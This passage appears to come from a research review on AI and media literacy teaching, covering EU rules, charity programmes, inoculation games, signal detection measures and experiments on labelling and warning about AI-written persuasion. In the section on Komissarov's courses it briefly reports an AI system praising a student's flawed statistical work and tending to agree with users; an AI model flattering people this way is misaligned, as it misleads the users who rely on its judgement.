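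The final law is a compromise, and it leaves out the wider population. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still requires organisations to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission and national governments must help them, for instance by publishing examples of how to comply. The stated reason for relaxing the duty was that it was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

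If a bank puts a chatbot on its website, Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires it to train the employees who run the chatbot, and to consider its customers when planning that training. The bank does not have to teach its customers anything, although they are the ones the chatbot might persuade to take out a loan. The article also does not mention persuasion, so an employer could probably comply with lessons on accuracy and data protection.

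More than half of US states have passed laws or taken other legislative action on media literacy, but schools have been slower to act, according to Media Literacy Now's *New U.S. Media Literacy Report Finds State Policy Accelerating* (2026). Charities provide much of the material that teachers use.

### Two American programmes

The News Literacy Project, a Washington-based non-profit founded in 2008, offers a free virtual classroom called Checkology. It has roughly 20 lessons and many shorter exercises, according to Publishers Weekly's *Teachers Help Students Anchor the News with Facts* (2025). More than 2.3 million students have used the organisation's materials, according to the DRK Foundation, one of its funders (*News Literacy Project*). Vraga and Tully's assessment for the charity, *The Checkology® Virtual Classroom 2024-2025 Report* (2025), shows that Checkology's core subject is news,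 and AI is a more recent addition.

One of the charity's AI exercises is a video series called "Two Truths and AI". In one example, viewers try to spot the fake among videos of abandoned buildings, and the series shows them how to debunk such content (News Literacy Project newsletter, 2026). The exercise is fun and probably useful, but the building videos contain no persuasive message for viewers to recognise.

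The charity also has a worksheet, described in another News Literacy Project newsletter, that uses real viral rumours to teach pupils aged about 11 and over to spot common tactics for misleading people. This is the closest of its exercises to the lesson on fearmongering in the Instagram video. But it deals with rumours in general, and a pupil would have to apply it to a chatbot's answer without help.

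MediaWise belongs to the Poynter Institute, a non-profit that trains journalists. In March 2025, MediaWise launched "AI Unlocked", five lessons for teenagers on Poynter's site, each built around a video. Its partner was a journalism training programme run by the broadcaster PBS News, which reaches over 9,500 educators through its free learning platform, according to Student Reporting Labs' *AI Unlocked*. MediaWise also runs a network of teenagers who check facts for other teenagers, which it expanded to six EU countries in 2025.

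Figures for reach are hard to compare because organisations count different things. For example, Poynter's *Impact Report* (2026) puts the audience of its travelling exhibition on journalism at more than 35,000, while just over 1,500 people attended the related events and media literacy programmes. The number of educators on a platform does not show how many pupils watched a video or finished a course.

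Both organisations come from journalism, and their teaching reflects its emphasis on checking facts. Fact-checking would quickly expose the made-up drowning study in the swimming-pool appeal, since a pupil could search for it and find nothing. It would be less useful against a chatbot that makes 37 claims in one conversation, most of them true.

### A course linked to inoculation

Komissarov has developed a theory of AI teaching based on McGuire's inoculation theory and applied it in two courses. In autumn 2025, 57 students met online for "Programming in Natural Language" and learned to build software with AI. Anthropic's Claude spoke aloud as a co-teacher, so students could hear it make mistakes and watch the human teacher disagree with it. "AI als Werkzeug" ("AI as a tool") is a twelve-module course in German for adults who have never used AI. It opened in January 2026, and Komissarov has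 not yet published results from it.

The courses have eight learning outcomes. The most important is deciding whether to accept an AI system's answer, check it or ask a human expert. Students practise by giving tasks a traffic-light colour according to how risky it would be to hand them to AI. A birthday poem is green, and a clause in a legal contract is red. Another outcome includes learning why AI systems tend to agree with their users. But five of the eight are about choosing tools and working well with them, so even these courses, which are about resisting AI's influence, mostly teach students to use AI.

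Komissarov illustrates the method with two students. One, an experienced programmer, let the AI design a whole application and accepted its suggestions without reviewing them. During a live demonstration, the program gave wrong results without any error message, which the student called "humiliating". The student still used AI for small pieces of code afterwards, but designed the overall structure and wrote the tests without it. The other student asked the AI to comment on a statistical method. It praised the work at length and missed a basic error that a classmate spotted at once. After that, the student always asked "what's wrong with this approach?" before asking for approval.

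The second student's question is an excellent habit and could be used in a lesson on flattery. The programmer's story has less to do with persuasion, because the AI wrote bad code. It is also an odd example of inoculation, which should involve a weakened dose, because failing in front of an audience sounds more like the full harm.

Two stories from a class of 57 can show that such a course can be run and that some students change their habits after an AI system lets them down, but not how many did so or whether the change lasted. Komissarov had no comparison group and did not measure students' trust in AI before or after the course. He admits he may have been quicker to notice cases that fitted his theory.

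The stories also fit the simpler explanation that people learn from their mistakes. Inoculation theory makes the stronger prediction that students will resist kinds of distortion they have not yet met, but neither story includes a later encounter with a different kind. Komissarov saw the connection with McGuire only after designing the course, so its design is a weak test of the theory. He proposes a randomised trial comparing his method with ordinary instruction and no teaching, based on how people use AI some time later.

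He also acknowledges that his framework does not cover people's emotional relationships with AI. Somebody could complete the course and be no better prepared for a companion app that claims to be hurt when they leave.

### Rhetoric, fakes and tools

These programmes use the same words, such as "critical thinking", for exercises that practise very different skills.

| Kind of teaching | Sample exercise | Source |
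|---|---|---|
| Technique teaching | Find the common misleading tactics in a viral rumour | News Literacy Project |
| Intent warning (nearest example) | Ask who benefits from a message, including AI companies | Vargas-Madriz and colleagues |
| Artefact training | Work out which video of abandoned buildings is AI-generated | News Literacy Project |
| How models work | Find a more accurate way to say "AI thinks" | AILit Framework |
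| Source checking | Compare a chatbot's restaurant tips for a tourist with other sources | AILit Framework |
| Using the tools | Generate mission statements and artwork for a new school club | AILit Framework |

Asking who benefits leaves pupils to work out the answer themselves, so it is not quite an intent warning. An actual warning would be easy to add, since the one in the housing experiment was only four sentences long.

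Rhetoric, meaning how a message persuades, is a small part of the European framework, part of one learning outcome in Komissarov's courses and a substantial part of the PISA draft. Of the teaching that has reached a large public, short videos probably focus most closely on persuasion techniques. Examples include those that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw have run as advertisements. These videos were made to address manipulation written by humans.

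The imbalance is understandable. A teacher can demonstrate a fake video in a minute, and parents and employers want young people to be able to use AI. Persuasion is also awkward to teach, because examples that matter to pupils are often political, and a teacher who criticises one side's rhetoric may get complaints from its supporters.

### Who pays

An AI company that pays for lessons about AI has an interest in what they include. Lessons on using chatbots well may bring it customers, and lessons on spotting other people's fakes do it no harm. The company has less reason to want a lesson on how its own assistant flatters people or stresses one side of an issue. The usual content of AI literacy programmes suits the companies, though this does not show that the companies are responsible for it.

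The News Literacy Project's funders include the DRK Foundation, which backed it in 2026. The charity's newsletter (2026) describes it as nonpartisan, which addresses concerns about party politics but not about AI companies.

MediaWise has relied on foundations for its AI work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported "AI Unlocked", and its president, Vilas Dhar, said in Poynter's announcement (2025) that he wanted students to engage with an AI-driven world "with confidence and discernment". The Carnegie Corporation's *The Poynter Institute* (2026) lists a two-year grant to MediaWise, made in June 2026, for a teaching certificate and classroom materials. Foundations do not sell chatbots, but they do have views about AI, and one that wants the public to be confident about it may not welcome lessons that make people wary.

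Providers could answer the concern better by publishing their grant terms, including whether a funder sees lessons before publication. Teachers can also look at the examples a course uses. If a course funded by an AI company demonstrates flattery with that company's own chatbot, the company probably has little control over what the course teaches.

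## Does the teaching sharpen judgement or only spread distrust?

In 1939, teachers complained that lessons on propaganda made pupils cynical, and nobody measured whether they were right. Psychologists can now measure this, but many evaluations have used only half of the necessary data. Researchers gave people a lesson, found that they rated false headlines as less credible than before, and concluded that the lesson had worked, without checking whether ratings of true headlines had also fallen.

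A pupil will rate false headlines as less credible whether a lesson has improved their judgement or they have decided to believe nothing. To tell which has happened, researchers must also show the pupil honest items and count how many the pupil rejects.

### Discernment and response bias

Researchers usually test this with signal detection theory, which separates discernment, the ability to tell two kinds of item apart, from response bias, a general tendency to call items suspect (or sound) regardless of what they are. The theory grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, as the psychologist Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft never misses one, but also raises many false alarms over static.

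Signal detection theory assumes that every message gives the reader some impression of how manipulative it is. Manipulative messages give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, since a clumsy honest appeal can look worse than a skilful dishonest one. The reader flags any message that seems more manipulative than their personal cut-off. A lesson can help the reader see a bigger difference between honest and manipulative messages, or it can just lower the cut-off.

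Researchers work out which has happened from two figures. The hit rate is the share of manipulative items that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest items that the person flags. Discernment (d′) and response bias (c) are then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 30% becomes −0.52. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell the two kinds apart. A negative c means the person leans towards flagging things, and a positive c means they lean towards letting things pass.

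Suppose a learner starts by flagging 60% of manipulative items and 30% of honest ones, and then takes one of two invented lessons.

| | Manipulative items flagged | Honest items flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After lesson A | 75% | 45% | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| After lesson B | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

A researcher who tested only manipulative items would give both lessons the same mark, even though lesson A made the learner more suspicious and hardly more discerning. On a test with equal numbers of manipulative and non-manipulative items, the learner would get 65% of the answers right both before and after lesson A, compared with 72.5% after lesson B.

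Lesson A looks worse outside a test, where most messages are probably honest. If 100 of the 1,000 posts in a feed were manipulative, the learner would catch 15 more of them after lesson A but would also wrongly flag 135 more honest posts.

Lesson B also changes c, even though the learner flags no more honest items than before. c depends on where the cut-off lies relative to the midpoint between the two kinds of item, and that midpoint moves when manipulative items become easier to recognise. A change in c alone therefore does not show that distrust has spread, and it is safer to check the false-alarm rate as well.

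Many studies use a simpler measure, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), a plan for a pooled analysis of such studies, warns that this score is biased. For example, someone who flags 10% of manipulative items and 2% of honest ones has a d′ of 0.77, almost the same as the learner's before any lesson, but the gap between the two percentages is 8 points instead of the learner's 30. A lesson that moved this person to the learner's pattern would nearly quadruple the gap, even though it had only made them quicker to flag items.

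When people rate items on a scale, researchers can repeat the calculation for every possible cut-off. They often summarise the results as the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

### The argument over inoculation games

In Bad News, a browser game played more than a million times, the player tries to win followers by spreading fake news using six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. Go Viral! is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19, supported by the UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization. Both games are based on inoculation theory and teach players to recognise manipulation techniques. Early studies reported that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing.

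*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed data from five papers on these games. In two of the papers, the original researchers had collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis or did not report them.

The five papers included eight groups of players. In seven of them, the AUC rose slightly after the game, by 0.01 to 0.03, but most of these gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Response bias moved towards suspicion in all eight groups, and in seven of them its standardised change was larger than that of the AUC. In one typical group of 96 players, the AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.75. Their response bias rose from 0.07 to 0.24, on a scale from −1 (calling everything true) to 1 (calling everything false).

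The largest study, with 13,564 players, showed a statistically significant gain in discernment (from 0.88 to 0.91), but it used only two true headlines, both about events the media had covered heavily. Players already rated these near the top of the scale before the game, so the study cannot accurately measure the game's effect on discernment.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of the problem. Four teams of psychology undergraduates in Canada each repeated an earlier study of Bad News, with 353 participants in total. Participants rated 24 false and 8 true tweets before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. All four teams reproduced the original finding that Bad News lowers belief in false tweets, and would have recorded four successes if they had used only false tweets. But the game also lowered belief in true tweets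 almost as much (by 0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 for false ones), and it did not improve participants' ability to tell true tweets from false ones, as measured by AUC.

The most impressive result in favour of Bad News came from a 2023 study of 1,002 people in India, whose discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the experiment in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Discernment, measured by AUC, barely changed (0.73 before, 0.72 after). Suspicion did not rise significantly either, so the game does not always make people more distrustful.

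Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, another large analysis, reports contrary results. It covers 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and is a network meta-analysis, which uses shared comparison groups to compare methods that have not been tested directly against each other. Inoculation and media literacy training did not improve discernment, and both changed response bias by making people more likely to call things false. Accuracy prompts (reminders to think about whether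 something is true) and feedback changed neither discernment nor response bias. Only financial incentives improved discernment without changing response bias.

### Why the analyses disagree

One reason is that they cover different studies. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked at two games, while Simchon and colleagues also included videos, which might work better. A video can explain a technique without making people spend 15 minutes in a game where nearly everything is fake.

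The two analyses also used different statistical methods. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested each experiment separately. Some experiments had fewer than 100 players, who rated only a handful of true headlines, so these tests would rarely have detected a small improvement. Simchon and colleagues used a model that estimates all the experiments together, which makes small effects easier to detect. The seven slight rises in the earlier analysis suggest there may be a small effect. If so, the two sides disagree less about discernment than their titles imply, and the question is whether an improvement of that size is worth having.

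Their conflicting results on suspicion are harder to explain. Rating the same items twice may itself make people warier, which could be why the Tetris players in the Canadian experiments became slightly warier. But the Bad News players became warier than the Tetris players, so repetition cannot fully explain the increase.

The researchers also have stakes in the result. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the favourable analysis, helped to develop Bad News. Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, more experiments like them would not remove it. Stafford doesn't know of any such flaw, and says the analysis made him more inclined to believe that inoculation works.

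The critics are not neutral either. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham favour a rival method, in which people learn from many examples with feedback. They also wrote up the new Indian experiment, with a third author, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work. The Canadian students had no obvious stake, but they tested only one game, on fellow students.

Pfänder and Altay said in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), slides from a talk about their planned analysis, that it was "not (yet) clear" whether such methods improve discernment or just increase scepticism. That is still a fair description, although Simchon and colleagues published a few months later. The games probably improve discernment a little at best, and in several experiments they have made players more suspicious. The case for the videos depends heavily on work by people who promote inoculation.

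Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why Bad News might not improve judgement. It gives players plenty of practice with fake news but very little with true news. Some of the techniques it teaches, such as polarising language, also appear in reputable newspapers. People already judge headlines fairly well by intuition, so explicit rules may add little.

Feedback might help with the first problem. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), including van der Linden, acknowledge that inoculation games may affect how people judge real news. In one of their experiments, with 2,558 participants, some people did feedback exercises after playing Bad News and others only played the game. According to figures compiled by Seabrooke and colleagues, suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations in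 the group that only played and by 0.16 in the group that also had feedback. The feedback group's discernment improved by 0.06, which is too little to matter much, so the exercises seem to have limited the harm more than they added any benefit.

### Emotional messages can be true

Learning to recognise a manipulation technique does not necessarily help people judge whether content is true. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 7,286 participants, using a common type of inoculation video that teaches people to spot emotional manipulation. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, viewers became better at identifying emotional manipulation but no better at telling true content from false. They improved at that only when they also received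 an accuracy prompt, which did not work by itself either.

The researchers think this may be because people tend to overlook accuracy on social media. The video would then give viewers something to look for, and the prompt would remind them to consider whether the content is true. This explanation would also fit the network meta-analysis, in which neither inoculation nor accuracy prompts improved discernment.

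The difference between the two skills may explain more of the dispute over inoculation. Simchon and colleagues asked whether people could tell reliable news from unreliable news. If the unreliable items in a test all use the techniques taught in the lesson, and the reliable ones do not, a person can do well by spotting techniques. That skill helps much less with judging whether a headline is true. Stephan Lewandowsky co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is not simply between rival camps.

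True messages are often emotional because the facts are. "Three children drown as ferry sinks" is upsetting even when written plainly. A tabloid might write "Heartbreak as doomed ferry drags three little angels to their deaths", which exploits the reader's feelings but reports the same event. Phillips, Wang and colleagues note that earlier research often confused emotional language with the kinds of claim that people tend to express emotionally. A pupil who notices the tabloid's language has learned something about the writer, but still doesn't know whether a ferry sank. A calm message can also be false, like the invented drowning study in the swimming-pool appeal.

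A technique is a useful sign of falsehood only if it is more common in false messages than in true ones. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, found emotional appeals in about 65% of 214,646 fact-checked claims. That figure means little without the rate in accurate news. If 60% of accurate reports also appealed to emotion, a reader who rejected every emotional message would have a d′ of only 0.13.

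Guo and colleagues therefore added a reminder to their own lesson that a persuasive technique does not by itself make a claim false. They first tested the lesson on language models simulating American adults. Without the reminder, the lesson made one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, worse at telling true claims from false ones. Its average belief rating for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale, while its rating for false claims did not fall. With the reminder, its ratings rose for true claims and fell for false ones.

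Guo and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on teaching people to recognise persuasion techniques in AI-generated content. In it, 749 American adults judged true claims and false ones that GPT-4o had written. Average belief in the true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group, whether or not people had studied the techniques or read a reminder, so the lesson did not make them cynical. It also did not significantly improve their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones, although it helped with claims on unfamiliar topics.

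### A video about what AI can do

Many AI lessons show people what the technology can do and leave them to draw their own conclusions, without teaching any techniques. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested two explainer videos of this kind on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023.

One video, just over two minutes long, showed how someone could use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make a fake news article and a realistic picture of Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. The other showed the same tools producing a poem about a car made of potatoes and a matching picture. A third group saw no video. The researchers chose the poem video as a more neutral example, to separate the effect of learning about AI from that of being warned about its dangers.

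All participants then saw eight news items, each with a headline and a picture. Four were genuine, and four were false and AI-generated. For each item, participants answered "Did the depicted event ever occur?" This was a good choice because participants had to judge whether the item was true rather than where it came from.

| Group | d′ (95% confidence interval) | c (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
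| No video | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.03) |
| Art video | printed as 0.52 (0.03 to 0.38) | −0.19 (−0.31 to −0.08) |
| Disinformation video | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.30) | −0.22 (−0.33 to −0.11) |

The figure of 0.52 is probably a misprint for a value near 0.2, because it lies outside its own confidence interval. As in the worked example, a negative c means a tendency to answer "fake".

The videos did not make people noticeably better at telling genuine news from false news (p = 0.73 for the difference between the groups). All three groups scored close to chance, partly because the researchers had tried to avoid items that were obviously true or obviously false. That left plenty of room for improvement, and with around 300 people in each group, a gain as large as the one from lesson B would probably have shown up.

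The evidence that the videos spread distrust is weaker. Both video groups leaned further towards "fake" than the group with no video, but the differences in c could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). A second analysis, of individual answers, found that people who saw the disinformation video were more likely to call an item fake (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.019). Someone who would otherwise call 50% of the items fake would call 54% fake after an effect of that size. The researchers found no sign that the effect was limited to false news.

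This second analysis treated more than 7,000 answers as independent even though each person gave eight, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is. The effect of the art video was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two videos, so the experiment cannot show that the political example was to blame. Tulin and colleagues conclude that general warnings about AI can damage trust in all news. They may be right, but their experiment provides stronger evidence that the videos did not help.

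Viewers' comments suggest a reason. Most people who saw the disinformation video said that it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore". The video gave them grounds to doubt what they saw but did not teach them any technique to look for or any way to check it. Tulin and colleagues recommend that lessons give practical guidance and direct people to reliable sources.

### People already doubt true news

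In experiments, people usually aren't too trusting to begin with, so a little extra suspicion would do more harm than if they were. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), pooled 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. Where the researchers had data on individuals, about four in five people could tell the two apart to some extent.

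Pfänder and Altay found that people tended to doubt true news more than they believed false news. The difference was small (0.32 standard deviations), and about 59% of individuals showed this tendency. A lesson that only adds suspicion would make the error worse for most of these people. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to improve judgement by increasing belief in true news than by reducing belief in false news.

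The Canadian results fit this pattern only loosely. Tulin and colleagues say that even people who saw no video leaned slightly towards "fake", but the confidence interval for that group includes zero.

Most of the studies that Pfänder and Altay pooled took their false headlines from fact-checking websites, and such headlines may be easier to recognise than most. Three papers instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them, and participants in those studies were less discerning and erred towards believing too much. A chatbot's claims are like these headlines in that no fact-checker has looked at them yet. People may therefore be more gullible with chatbots than the overall average suggests, and a lesson that made them somewhat warier could do some good.

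If most people can already tell true from false when asked, a lack of skill may not be the main problem. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people sometimes lack the motivation to use their skill, or are not paying attention. The effect of financial incentives in the network meta-analysis supports this, since money can make people try harder without teaching them to recognise techniques such as the false dilemma.

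People also use their skills selectively. Pfänder and Altay found that people were much more sceptical of news that did not suit their politics than of news that did (by 0.78 standard deviations), though no better or worse at telling whether it was true. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats this "myside bias" as a third factor alongside discernment and overall suspicion.

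Myside bias matters for technique teaching because a list of devices is easy to use against opponents. Suppose a lesson leads pupils to flag 20 percentage points more of the other side's messages, honest or not, and 20 points fewer of their own side's. If the test contains equal numbers from each side, the overall hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, and so do d′ and c. The results would show no effect, although the pupils had become more partisan. To detect this, researchers would need to test pupils on honest and manipulative messages from both sides and report the false alarms for each side separately.

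## Does it protect readers of AI-written articles and posts?

Readers of an AI-written article or post cannot question its author as they could a chatbot, so they must judge it from the text, what they already know and whatever they look up. Researchers have tried to help them by telling them that AI wrote the text, by explaining beforehand why AI is unreliable, and by teaching them to recognise persuasive techniques. These measures often make people rate AI or its output as less trustworthy, but they have seldom made opinions harder to change. The few tests of teaching people to recognise techniques have had conflicting results.

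### AI labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest measure, an AI label. Each of 1,601 American adults read a message supporting a policy on one of four subjects: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), drug imports, salaries for college athletes, or the legal liability of social media platforms. GPT-4o wrote the messages, using evidence and expert opinion, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They chose subjects on which few people have firm views, so that opinions would move easily and any effect of the label would be easier to see.

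The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message. Support rose by 9.74 points on average.

About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed the label, but their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even the largest reduction within that interval would be less than a fifth of the message's effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

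The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human-expert label, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was 1.82 points after the researchers excluded people who had not believed their label (p = 0.063). Older readers reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, though the result was only just significant. Readers may therefore be slightly less persuaded by text labelled as AI-written than by text labelled as written by a human expert. But ordinary human writing carries no expert label, so the comparison with unlabelled text matters more for policy.

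Gallegos and colleagues think the label made no difference because the messages argued logically from evidence, and people find such arguments credible whoever makes them. They expect labels to reduce persuasion more when AI-written messages sound more human, for example by telling personal stories. The label also called the AI an expert, which may have reassured some readers. It is also not obvious that the label should have made readers less persuaded, since the researchers had checked the facts and an argument's soundness does not depend on who wrote it.

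AI labels sometimes lower people's opinion of a text. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Ji and Zhang in which participants rated messages correcting health misinformation as less persuasive when they were labelled "AI-written", whether a person or a machine had written them. But people can rate a message as unpersuasive and still be persuaded by it.

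Familiarity with AI does not seem to help much either. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the label had no more effect on people who had used AI tools before than on people who had not. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* concludes that experience with technology does not stop people from finding false AI-generated medical information credible.

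### Discrediting the source in advance

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave readers several reasons to doubt what they read, which a label does not do. In the first of two experiments, with 603 American adults, most participants read a one-sided article written by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The byline named either ChatGPT or an invented human author, Alex Kennedy. A control group read about the retirement of a radio host.

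Before the article with the ChatGPT byline, one group read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems reflect the biases of the human writing they learn from, sometimes make absurd or false claims, and cannot tell accurate information from inaccurate. Spearing and colleagues call this source-focused inoculation, but "source warning" is a better description because the passage did not include a weakened example of the coming argument. Another group saw ChatGPT's usual disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Before the article, a further group read a passage praising AI's access to knowledge and its safeguards.

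After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 0 to 10. One statement was that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit the whole of society. The average rating measured how much they relied on the article. Participants also rated eight statements about their trust in AI-generated information.

The article influenced readers under either byline, with no significant difference between the two. The source warning lowered trust in AI, but people who had read the warning agreed with the article's position almost as much as people who had not. Neither the disclaimer nor the praise had a significant effect on trust or agreement.

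The second experiment, with 620 people, used a more deceptive article and a more detailed warning. ChatGPT had invented experts, conferences and statistics for the article, including a Professor Michael Roberts whose research supposedly linked tax incentives to a 30% rise in innovation. The source warning, now 301 words long, explained that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and studies and attribute them to real or fake experts, and that people with a hidden agenda can use AI to mislead. It therefore included some teaching about techniques and something close to an intent warning.

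Some participants instead read a 77-word debunking after the article. It said fact-checking had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it set out common criticisms of trickle-down economics. Another group received both the source warning and the debunking.

The effects below are approximate and given in standard deviations. They are calculated from the published test results, assuming the groups were of equal size. Each effect is relative to people who read the same article attributed to ChatGPT and had no other help.

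| Experiment and treatment | Fall in trust in AI | Fall in agreement with the article | Share of the article's influence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: source warning | 0.43 | 0.07 (not significant) | 89% |
| Second: source warning | 0.38 | 0.25 (not significant) | 70% |
| Second: debunking | Not significant | 0.36 | 57% |
| Second: source warning and debunking | 0.72 | 0.65 | 24% |

Spearing and colleagues conclude that only the combination eliminated the article's influence. By this calculation, about a quarter of the influence remained, which is too little to distinguish from none with about 100 people per group. The longer source warning may also have helped by itself. Its effect was not statistically significant, but it also didn't differ significantly from the effect of the debunking.

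Spearing and colleagues' main explanation for the gap between trust and influence is that readers did not know enough to find the flaws in the article. A person who distrusts AI but knows little about tax policy has no counterarguments. The debunking supplied some, which would explain why the source warning worked better alongside it. The researchers also suggest that readers may have felt sure they would notice falsehoods, or may have found the arguments plausible because they already partly agreed with them.

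Another possible reason is that readers may have had little at stake in the topic. Wood and Quinn's review of forewarning found that warnings had almost no effect in such cases, and Spearing and colleagues chose trickle-down economics partly because people tend not to have a firm stance on it. A source warning might work better before an article about the reader's own pension. The four-sentence warning in Orchinik and Rand's housing experiments worked far better, but it came before a live conversation and put more emphasis on one-sidedness and the intent to persuade. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

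The success of debunking is weak evidence for education, because debunking requires someone to have already checked the article in question. Participants also learned from it, about a minute before the questions, roughly which views the researchers considered mistaken. Trickle-down economics is a contested theory, so agreeing with it less does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Neither experiment included an accurate AI-written article on the subject, so they cannot show whether the source warning would have made people dismiss that too.

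### Pointing out the techniques

If readers are persuaded because they cannot see what is wrong with a text, showing them how it persuades should help. Peng, Meng and Ling (2024), in *The media literacy dilemma*, tested this with 139 people, who each read four health articles. The two true articles said that caffeine is linked to a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease and that a tick bite can cause an allergy to red meat. The two false ones claimed that cashews can replace antidepressants and that imported pet food might be radioactive.

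One group had no help, and another had a checklist from the US National Library of Medicine. A third group saw ChatGPT's analysis of the persuasive strategies in each article straight after reading it. The strategies included fear appeals, personal anecdotes and the misuse of scientific evidence. The researchers had removed errors from the analyses beforehand. They also seem to have written the articles themselves, so the study tested whether AI can teach people about persuasive techniques, not whether people can resist persuasion written by AI.

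The analyses made people worse at judging the false articles. On a credibility scale from 1 to 5, where 1 was the right answer for a false article, people who saw the analyses gave an average rating of 3.18 (mild belief), compared with 2.68 (mild disbelief) for people who had no help. The two groups' ratings of true articles did not differ significantly. The effects of the analyses and the checklist did not differ significantly for either kind of article.

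Peng and colleagues suggest that readers may have distrusted ChatGPT or resented its advice, but they measured neither reaction. Perhaps readers also took a calm list of persuasive strategies as praise for the writing.

The result is too weak to show that naming persuasion techniques backfires. The group that saw the analyses had only 31 people left after the researchers excluded 13 who had failed a comprehension test on them. Excluding them should, if anything, have made the analyses look more effective, but it also made the groups less comparable. Baydili and colleagues add that participants read prepared analyses and could not discuss them with ChatGPT. Still, the result gives anyone planning a browser tool that flags persuasive language a reason to test whether it makes false articles more believable.

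Guo and colleagues ran a larger experiment that did use AI-generated false claims. Their full lesson described 13 groups of persuasive strategies, how common each is in misinformation and which tend to occur together. Participants practised on three claims with feedback and read the reminder that persuasion does not prove a claim false. They then rated 20 claims, 13 of them false, on a scale from 1 to 7.

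Among people who had the lesson, the gap between average ratings for true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than among people who had no lesson, a difference that could be due to chance. For claims on topics they described as unfamiliar, the gap was 0.42 points wider (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 for familiar topics. The chance of rating a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one rose from 76% to 80% (p = 0.047).

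The lesson helped most with unfamiliar topics, which makes sense because people who know the facts have less need to judge a claim by how it is presented. However, participants rated their familiarity after the lesson, which may have affected their ratings. In the groups taught about persuasive strategies, 85% of people finished the lessons, compared with 92% in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been keener. GPT-4o wrote the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so participants could have done well partly by noticing a difference in style.

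People who had taken the full lesson rarely mentioned its strategies when explaining their ratings of false claims. They named one 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for people who had no lesson. Either they applied the lesson without saying so, or most of them did not apply it. A very similar lesson widened the gap by 1.29 points when GPT-4o-mini simulated American adults. Developers who test lessons on simulated readers may therefore greatly overestimate the effect on real ones.

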